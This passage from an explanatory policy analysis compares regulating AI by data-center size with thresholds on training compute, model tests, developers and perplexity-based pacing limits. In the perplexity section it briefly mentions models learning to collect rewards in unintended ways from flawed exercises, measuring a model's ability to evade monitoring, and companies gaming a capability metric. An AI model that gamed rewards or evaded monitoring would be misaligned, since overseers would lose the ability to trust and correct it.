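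Legal limits on sharing information are another obstacle. According to a University of Texas guide by COMPASS (2025), Texas utilities may share what customers tell them about duplicate requests only with the state's utility commission and the grid operator, under confidentiality protections. The EU regulation keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential and publishes totals. H.R. 9183 would make reports public except for trade secrets and confidential business information, which could easily include performance per watt. EPA would still have that figure, but the bill doesn't require EPA to share it with an agency that oversees AI.

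Congress could authorize that sharing and, if it did so clearly, override state confidentiality rules. A narrow law might let an AI agency see a site's location, owner and peak power, but not the minute-by-minute readings that could reveal business secrets. The law would also have to say whether the agency could use the data to punish a company or only to decide which sites to ask about. Without such limits, operators would have a reason to tell their utility as little as possible, which could make the forecasts that grid planners need to prevent blackouts less accurate.

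Some operators could avoid the utility by generating their own power. FERC handles co-located sites separately and leaves them out of its definition of a large load, and an off-grid campus would not apply for a grid connection. H.R. 9183 would still cover such a campus, because its threshold counts rated capacity wherever the electricity comes from. An AI agency that relied on grid records alone would gradually lose track of the companies most able to pay for their own power plants.

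## The case for regulating models and developers instead of sites

An electricity meter records how much power a campus uses but not what its chips compute. Some people conclude that AI law should ignore the size of sites and place duties on the companies that develop models. Others oppose size rules because they want more campuses built quickly and expect new rules to cause delays. These critics agree on little besides their opposition to site rules. Some would let the government block a dangerous training run, which is a much heavier restriction than a registry of buildings.

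### Why a site may be the wrong unit

A large cloud campus can have thousands of customers. Suppose one site runs a bank's fraud detector, a weather forecast and the training of a frontier model. All three count toward the size that triggers regulation, though only the training run is a concern. If the developer moves that run to another campus, the danger moves too, but the first site keeps its legal duties because its size hasn't changed.

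The same chips can do dangerous work one month and harmless work the next. A cluster that has just trained a model capable of cyberattacks can switch to translating documents without any change to the building, its power supply or its cooling. A size threshold would also treat two equally large campuses alike, even if one belonged to a developer that tests its models thoroughly and the other to a developer that hardly tests them.

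The developer also controls most of the precautions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists some that only a developer can take primary responsibility for, such as checking training data for security problems, making a model resist users who try to trick it, and giving it to the government for testing before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues similarly that the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. At New Carlisle, Amazon runs the buildings and Anthropic develops the models, so a law that made the site's operator responsible for these precautions would apply to the wrong company. Guarding the buildings is an exception, because their operator has to do that.

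### Training-compute thresholds

The most common alternative is to regulate models based on the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26, the same one that Executive Order 14110 had set for models alongside its reporting rule for clusters.

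*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the best case for such numbers. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and nobody can train a frontier model without a lot of it. The cost runs to millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A developer can also estimate the number before training begins. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need:

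6 × (500 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

The article recommends using the threshold only as a filter. A model above it would be examined more closely, and test results would determine whether it needed anything more. This answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models can be dangerous too, but only if the law has another way to cover them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify that.

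There is no standard way to count the computation used to train a model. Many published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU counts all computation meant to improve the model before its release, including that used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations could therefore depend on the counting method.

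### Do site thresholds have the same weaknesses?

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less effective over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that they have the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two and a half years. A site threshold would weaken just as much, because a campus a tenth the size could then train the model in the same time. Unlike a threshold in operations, a site threshold in megawatts also becomes less effective as newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

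A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. The computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024, so a threshold that only the leaders reach today will soon apply to much smaller companies. Ball worries that some of them couldn't afford to comply. Legislators could raise the threshold to spare them, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The same dilemma applies to a site registry, though a mistake matters less if the only duty is to fill in a form.

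In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the critics their best evidence so far. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many of these models could still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Whether they are below California's depends partly on whether McCandlish's figure includes all the reinforcement learning that California counts. But a threshold meant to cover frontier models is unreliable if they come this close to falling below it. The figure also weakens the case for site thresholds, since a campus like Abilene could do 10^26 operations in less than two days.

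Improvements after pretraining are a bigger problem for a training-compute threshold than for a site threshold. Ball points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which became much better at hard problems through reinforcement learning. Counting the extra operations helps, but the total hardly changes if a little more training makes a model much more capable. A site threshold counts the chips at a campus whether they are used for pretraining or reinforcement learning, so it still covers hardware that a developer moves from one to the other. However, it doesn't show whether the model has improved.

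Counting hardware has its clearest advantage for inference, because the training total includes none of that computation. Serving a popular model to customers can take several orders of magnitude more operations than training it. The chips that do this work still count toward the size of a site, unless the operator spreads them over many smaller sites.

### Testing what a model can do

The direct way to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon is to test it. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed such testing in July 2026 in the Secure AI Act, S. 5061. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill contains no fixed compute threshold. The bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. A board based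 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and revise them as models changed.

A company would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or pay at least $100,000 for each day it was available without the resulting guidance. The agency could suggest fixes but couldn't require them or stop the release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a similar but voluntary review up to 30 days before release.

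This approach avoids the problem of algorithmic progress, because it covers a dangerous model however little compute the company used to train it. Its weakness is that a company has to train a model before anyone can test it. S. 5061, like S. 5616, also would not cover a model that a company used only internally. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's charts in December included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Tests can also miss an ability that users discover later.

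Warner also proposed a companion bill, S. 5054, that would require data centers with a power demand of at least 25 MW to disclose their water and electricity use, whether or not they run AI. Together, the bills would regulate models for national security reasons and data centers for their physical burdens, roughly the division that critics of size-based AI rules recommend.

### Regulating the company

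Ball thinks that even "the model" is a poor unit to regulate. Developers update their models' weights almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, so it may become unclear when one model ends and the next begins. A company is more stable, and rules on it could cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, along with its security, its research practices and how it makes decisions about risk.

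That would close the gap in S. 5061 for unreleased models. Developers would also gain nothing by splitting a training run to stay below a threshold, because the duties would apply to the developer. The law would still need a test for which companies it covers. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check, but a new company with rich investors could build a powerful model before it had many customers. A site registry might reveal such a company earlier if the company built its own campus, but not if it rented.

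Ball's plan is gentler than most rules for companies. Developers could choose to be supervised by private bodies that the government had authorized, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Ball prefers several competing supervisors to one agency because he doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt fast enough. The problem is that a reckless company could decline to join, and although it would remain exposed to lawsuits, those usually come after the harm.

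### The argument over a speed limit

In the fall of 2026 the leading companies began to discuss limits on their own progress. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. His essay in November outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators who work inside each company
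- "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors
- rules on the pace of frontier development

The government would be able to block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. None of the five elements is about the size of a site.

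A speed limit needs a speedometer. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each time the model predicts a token, it gives some probability p to the one that actually comes next. Over a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Researchers also call this score pretraining loss, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, and would then set the next limit.

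Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's models have been approaching that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that their log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's range would take about seven weeks at the newer rate, compared with 11 months at the older one, so companies would have to agree on the first limit soon for it to matter.

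On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

One difficulty is comparing different companies' models. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). If two models give a word the same total probability, but one splits it into two tokens instead of one, that model's average loss per token is half as large, so it looks better even though its prediction is the same. An independent body could fix this by testing every company's models on the same text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover think would be fairly easy (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a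 pacing proposal*, 2026).

Cheating is a more serious problem, because a company that wanted to stay within the limit would want a worse score. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, which makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some legitimate changes to training could also worsen the score. They also warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, the unused progress could lead to a sudden jump in capability. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because time gained now is worth having and companies could improve a flawed standard later.

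Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measurements and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it measures only pretraining and misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

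OpenAI's record over a longer period supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores. Anyone who looked only at perplexity would have seen little progress in those years.

Kaplan also thought companies could easily make their scores look worse, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In reinforcement learning, a model does exercises and learns to get rewards, and if the exercises are flawed it can learn to get them in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and said there was evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds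 up AI research.

Kaplan's objections are convincing against perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed using it with "other measurements," so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. Their disagreement is still a problem for people who would regulate models instead of sites. Two leading companies with full access to their own data haven't settled on a number for how capable a model is, whereas the megawatt has an agreed definition.

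### The argument for building without new limits

The Trump administration treats the construction of AI campuses as a national goal. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025, uses a size threshold to support large projects, unlike the thresholds in earlier sections, which trigger regulation. Projects that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work, or whose sponsors commit at least $500 million, can qualify for faster federal permits, simpler environmental reviews and financial support. The order also directed agencies to make federal land available.

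Trump's order replaced one that President Biden had signed six months earlier. Both orders offered federal land for large AI sites, but Trump's dropped Biden's requirements that developers pay for their own power infrastructure, meet security standards and evaluate their models' implications for national security.

The industry's main argument is that electricity supply will determine which country leads in AI. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added only 51 GW, and it urged the United States to build 100 GW a year. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce much less than their rated capacity on average, so the real gap is smaller than eight to one, though still large. American companies have better access to advanced chips than Chinese companies do, but they need electricity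 to run them, so a rule that delayed American campuses would waste the advantage that export controls are supposed to protect.

Delay could also send customers to Malaysia or the Gulf, where American officials have less control over security, and leave the United States with fewer sites to inspect. The country would lose the jobs and taxes that come with construction, as well as some of the benefits of AI, such as faster medical research.

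This is a strong argument against a long freeze or a slow licensing system, especially if China is only about six months behind. It applies only weakly to reporting, because the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have delayed construction. The 2025 order makes reporting easier to defend, because a developer that wants a faster permit has to tell the government where its project is and how much power it needs. Officials could ask for an estimate of computing capacity on the same form.

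Many delays also have little to do with AI rules, because campuses wait for power lines, gas turbines and local approval. A town that expects higher bills or more noise may fight a project, so a rule that makes the developer pay for grid upgrades could speed up construction in some places. The industry's case is strongest against requirements a company must meet before it builds or switches on a campus, especially if the agency has no deadline for its decision.

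### The reply from supporters of site rules

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world can't see inside AI companies, and offers three measures to help: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three require data from inside the company, as do a count of training operations and a perplexity score. Outsiders had overestimated the computation behind Claude until McCandlish chose to correct them, and they can't easily check the correction.

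The companies also have a stake in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside his company. A conflict of interest is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't come from the developer, even though it doesn't make a proposal wrong. Evaluators inside the company would help a lot if the company can't choose which of them to keep.

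A campus, by contrast, is visible from outside before its first training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, those runs needed so much computing power and energy that regulators could follow a company's plans by tracking its resources, and could roughly predict how good its next model would be. Reinforcement learning and better algorithms have made that prediction less reliable, but a gigawatt campus is still as hard to hide as before.

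Supporters of site rules can therefore accept that the building itself isn't dangerous and still argue that a large site is a good reason to ask its owner and main customers what they are training. Any resulting duties, such as tests and safety plans, could still fall on the developer. A registry of large sites would do little about a capable model trained on a modest number of rented chips, and judging by the Claude figures, such models may already exist.

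## How well the size of a site predicts what its AI can do

The size of a site limits how much training it can do in a given time. It doesn't show whether the owner trains anything there or how good the resulting model is. Calculating the limit is still useful for comparing the thresholds that lawmakers have stated in different units, one of which is more than a hundred times as high as another.

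### From megawatts to days of training

The calculation converts electricity into a number of chips, the chips into a computing speed, and the speed into a time. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. This is close to the 1.3 kilowatts at the start of the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The chip's top speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, half the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses.

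Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a well-run project gets 40 percent of the top speed. The amount of training in this example is 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. So:

chips = power ÷ 1.4 kW

days = 10^26 ÷ (chips × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 86,400)

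A 20 MW site has room for about 14,300 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they do 4.9 × 10^23 operations in a day (86,400 seconds), so they need 205 days to do 10^26 operations.

| Size of site | H100s | Total power | Top speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (November 2026 export rule) | 758 | 1.1 MW | 7.5 × 10^17 | 10.6 years | 53 years |
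| 20 MW (S. 4214) | 14,300 | 20 MW | 1.4 × 10^19 | 205 days | 2.8 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Executive Order 14110) | 101,000 | 142 MW | 10^20 | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1 GW | 714,000 | 1,000 MW | 7.1 × 10^20 | 4 days | 21 days |

A company that trains with 8-bit numbers could halve all these times. Clark assumed 8-bit training and calculated 34.7 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations. The table implies about 70 million in 16-bit, about twice as many, so the two calculations agree. Clark would also add 50% for bugs and hardware problems, which would lengthen the 20 MW run from 205 days to about ten months.

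For training, the export rule's limit is very low. A restricted customer renting just under 12,000,000 TPP would need a decade for a run that a gigawatt campus could finish in a few days. The 20 MW threshold is harder to judge because companies no longer put H100s in new sites. Each GB200 at Colossus 2 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and needs 1.9 kilowatts, or 2.7 with 40 percent added for cooling and electrical losses.

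With these newer chips, a 20 MW site holds about 7,500 processors, equivalent to 18,800 H100s, and takes 156 days to perform 10^26 operations. With the lower overhead that Epoch AI assumes for the biggest cloud companies, the time falls to 133 days. A site at the threshold of the proposed freeze could therefore train a model covered by California's law in well under a year, even with Clark's allowance for trouble.

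### Equal megawatts, unequal computing power

The table assumes one kind of chip, but chips differ a lot in how much they compute with the same electricity. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it had about 113,000 working chips, nearly all of them Huawei's Ascend 910C. That is slightly more than the first batch of 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. But a 910C has only about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 278,000 for the Colossus 2 batch. The difference in IT power was much smaller, with 170 MW at Horinger and 210 MW for the Colossus 2 batch.

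A law with a threshold of 150 MW would treat those two installations alike, although one could finish a training run in less than a third of the time the other would need. A threshold based on the number of chips would do no better. In early November 2026, Horinger had 18 percent of the IT power of the whole of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its computing capacity.

The Horinger figure is uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, having inferred the number of chips from the site's cooling equipment and Huawei's sales. The efficiency gap is therefore calculated from the chips' specifications, not measured at the site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW. That is about 560 per megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger and 1,180 at Colossus 2, so Horinger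 is not an outlier among sites with Huawei chips.

Newer chips don't always provide more computing power per megawatt, either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the next building at the Horinger site, which will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. An official who assumed that efficiency always improves would overestimate the building's computing power by a factor of two or more.

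Part of a site may not be used for AI. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out. A threshold in acres or floor area would include the North zone, while one in megawatts would give it less weight.

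Judging a site by its plans leads to even larger errors. The cooling on Horinger's four finished buildings can support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks have chips, which reduces the figure to 216 MW, and one building hasn't started running, which leaves 170 MW. The building now under construction would raise the total to 351 MW in 2028, and according to one unconfirmed report the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

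Meta's Hyperion campus is a more extreme case. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that it would have no computing capacity running at the start of December 2026 but 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. Planned size gives useful warning of future capacity, but using it to measure what sites can train this year would rank Hyperion above sites that are already running.

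### Capacity and actual training

Even an exact count of a site's working chips gives only an upper limit on how much training it could do. DeepSeek, for example, is building a data center in Inner Mongolia that should eventually draw gigawatt-scale power. TechNode (2026) reported that the company currently plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there and use them all for inference. By Epoch AI's estimate for that chip, they would equal nearly 80,000 H100s, about as many as Horinger has today. Judging by size alone, the site would be a likely place to train a Chinese frontier model.

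Plans can change, but how a site divides its computing power between training and inference matters for any prediction of what its AI can do. If the owner of a gigawatt of H100s uses three quarters of them to serve customers, the remaining quarter would take 16 days to perform 10^26 operations, instead of the four days all of them would take. Epoch AI thinks most of the industry's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

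A large site can also train a frontier model quickly. New Carlisle alone could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models in under four days each, so its size (1,037 MW) is almost no help in determining whether it has trained none, one or twenty of them.

The company with the largest site does not always have the best model. At the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus campus had more computing capacity than any other site in Epoch AI's data. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic uses at least six large sites, all owned by other companies. A company's total computing capacity across sites probably predicts what its models can do better than the size of any one campus does, though skill and data matter too.

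Small sites also gain from better algorithms. If the nine-month doubling continues, then in three years the 758 H100s in the first row of the table could train a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model in eight months instead of ten and a half years, and the 20 MW site could do it in 13 days.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, which would take the largest run from 5 × 10^26 operations to around 6 × 10^28 in three years. A small site would be far behind the leaders by then, but it could still produce a model with the abilities that worry people today. A threshold meant to find the leading developers will therefore increasingly differ from one meant to find dangerous abilities.

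### How many copies a site can run

Once a model exists, the same chips determine how much work it can do at once. A group of chips loads the model's weights and then serves many sessions in parallel, each with its own task. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses "agent" to mean one such session that runs continuously. If each session counts as a copy of the model, a site can run a very large number of copies.

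A benchmark called AA-AgentPerf gives a starting point. It replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a machine can serve without becoming too slow, NVIDIA explains. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 chip served 57.5 agents, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. A gigawatt site has room for about 376,000 of these chips if they need as much power as the GB200s at Colossus 2. That gives:

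376,000 × 57.5 ≈ 22 million agents

The same results list 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would give 61 million agents for a 1-gigawatt site. But that implies less than 1 kilowatt per chip, about half of what the processors at Colossus 2 need even without cooling, so the per-chip figure is safer for estimating a whole site. The number of agents also depends on how fast each one has to run. When each has to produce only 20 tokens a second, the number is 91,507 per megawatt, according to Forkast.

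The most capable models need more hardware per agent. Li and Bye estimated that the AI hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. With top-tier models, the same hardware would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so those hours correspond to 33 million to 167 million agents, 11 to 57 times fewer than with DeepSeek's model.

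At the same ratio, a gigawatt site could run roughly 400,000 to 1.9 million top-tier agents, which together would work as many hours as 1.6 million to 8 million people. A 20 MW site could run 8,000 to 38,000. These estimates are based on a vendor's tuned machines and a wide range for the best models, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Still, the estimates would have to be too high by a very large factor for a big campus not to resemble a big workforce.

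Numbers like these matter even if nobody trains a model at the site. A model that can find flaws in software is more dangerous when 100,000 copies can search different programs at the same time. If models can do much of the work of AI research, a site that runs tens of thousands of copies around the clock could speed up development of the next model, wherever the company trains it. Someone who steals a model's weights also needs chips to run it, so the size of the thief's site limits the damage.

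Scale isn't necessary for every kind of harm, though. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues described, a model with publicly available weights built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. At the $2 an hour that Clark assumed in 2024, $1,000 would rent a single H100 for about three weeks, and no size threshold could cover a computer that small.

Operations per second are also a poor measure of inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read a large amount of data from memory and often exchange results with other chips, so its memory and connections can limit it more than its arithmetic does. Li (2026) built an index that includes memory and connections (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Using that index and chip sales, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while 8-bit computing capacity grew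 by a factor of 2.6 (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

Under the export threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, the number of agents a customer could run depends heavily on the chip. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the threshold allows about 758 of them. At the 1.4 agents per chip in Wccftech's results, they would run about 1,100 agents. The threshold allows only about 300 GB300s, but those would run more than 17,000. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark requires quick answers, which the older chips struggle to deliver. Even so, a customer would gain far more from new chips than one would expect from TPP alone.

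Estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper vary so much that nobody can project these numbers far. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared prices across 3,208 models and found that the price for a given quality fell by 0.73 log points, or about half, each year. But the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. A forecast of how many tasks a site could finish next year therefore depends heavily on which estimate it uses.

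### How quickly a number goes out of date

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. The difference should mostly come from more efficient chips. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4, which is consistent with the yearly gain in hardware efficiency of roughly 40 percent reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

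Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but it expects the capacity of the largest site to return to its trend soon after that.

A fixed threshold in operations per second covers more sites over time. In September 2024, the largest known site was just short of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. By the end of May 2026, about 20 sites in Epoch AI's data were above that level. A fixed threshold in megawatts also covers more sites over time. If chips improve by 40 percent a year, a 20 MW site will reach 10^20 operations per second in about five years. Reaching that speed with H100s takes 142 MW.

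An indexed threshold changes every year by a formula in the law. The difficulty is choosing what the formula should hold constant. This is what would happen to a 20 MW threshold under four choices, using the growth rates above and the nine-month doubling for algorithms:

| What stays constant | Yearly change | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of megawatts | None | 20 MW | 20 MW |
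| Computing capacity at the threshold | Divide by 1.4 | 14 MW | 7 MW |
| Ability of a model the site could train in a given time | Divide by 3.5 | 6 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Share of the largest site's power | Multiply by 2.3 | 46 MW | 240 MW |

After three years, the thresholds range from 0.5 MW to 240 MW, a factor of about 500, and the formulas behind both extremes could be described as adjustments for technical progress. Someone who fears what a model can do has a reason to want the lowest threshold, which would cover a huge number of ordinary data centers, while someone who wants to watch only the leading companies would choose the highest.

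The growth rates can change after a law passes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months up to 2025, compared with every seven months in the newer data on sites. Over five years, the slower rate produces about 100-fold growth and the faster one nearly 400-fold. A legislature that wrote the slower rate into its formula in 2025 would already be underestimating growth.

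A relative threshold avoids such forecasts by comparing sites with one another. The simplest version would cover the ten largest. In Epoch AI's data for the end of May 2026, the tenth-largest site was Google's in Columbus, with 220,000 H100-equivalents, and three others had about 210,000. Epoch AI's estimates for sites of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, so an outsider couldn't tell which of the four belonged on the list. Owners know only their own capacity, and a company could gain or lose a legal duty because of changes at another company's site.

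The list would also change quickly. Only two of the ten largest sites of May 2025 were still in the top ten a year later. A Microsoft site called Project Osmium fell from second place to outside the top ten, although its capacity stayed at 150,000 H100-equivalents. It was no safer than before and could still have done 10^26 operations in about 20 days. Epoch AI may have missed some large sites in either year, but with growth this fast most sites would lose their places anyway.

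A cutoff set as a percentage of the leading system's performance works better than one based on rank. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted systems with at least 1 percent of the leader's performance. With Colossus 2 as the leader, that cutoff would be about 14,750 H100-equivalents today, or roughly 12 MW of IT power with the same chips. If the government published the leader's capacity once a year, owners could check whether their own sites met the cutoff without knowing about any others.

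If the threshold were a percentage of the largest site's size, older sites would still fall below it as the largest site grew, but legislators could keep any site that had crossed the threshold on the register until its owner removed the chips. The register would grow each year, but this would be a small burden if owners only had to file a short report. A percentage is a bad choice for a cap or a license, because the leading company would raise everyone's limit, including its own, by building a larger site.

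## What a threshold would have to measure and where one site ends

A law that sets a size threshold also has to say what officials should count and which buildings they should add together, and these choices can matter more than the number itself. For example, the 20 MW threshold in S. 4214, the proposed freeze on construction, could apply to one campus or to everything a company has joined by optical fiber, depending on how a court reads "otherwise connected sites."

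### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Cost to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | Top arithmetic speed of the site | Memory, networking, and bit length unless the law states it | Low: chip inventory times published speed |
| Aggregate TPP | Arithmetic speed, adjusted for bit length | Memory and networking | Low: chip inventory times export score |
| Chip count | Amount of hardware | Large differences between chips | Very low |
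| Rated power capacity | The most electricity the site could need | Efficiency of the chips and what they do | Very low: design and utility documents |
| Power drawn | How hard the site is working | What it is working on | Moderate: metering and a rule for averaging |
| Rack density | Whether racks can hold AI hardware | How many such racks there are | Low: design documents |
| Liquid cooling | Whether the hardware is probably dense | AI sites that use air cooling | Low: design documents |
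| Network speed | Whether chips could work on one job | Whether they do | Moderate: many links of different kinds |
| Floor or land area | Effect on the landscape | Almost everything about computing | Very low |

Computing capacity is closest to what people worried about AI want to know, but operations per second is an ambiguous unit. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110 represents twice as many H100s in 16-bit numbers as in 8-bit ones:

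16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The owner of 75,000 H100s would therefore have had to report them under one reading but not the other. Senator Romney's bill, S. 5616, had the same problem. Its text counts "integer or floating-point operations," which covers two types of number but doesn't specify their length. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. If a "theoretical maximum" included that speed, about 25,000 H100s would be enough to reach the threshold.

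Total processing performance (TPP) avoids most of this confusion, because an H100 has the same score at 8 and 16 bits and BIS doesn't count the extra speed from skipping zeros. Drafters could set the threshold at 800 million TPP if they had 8-bit numbers in mind, or 1.6 billion if they had 16-bit ones in mind, and owners wouldn't have to guess which they meant.

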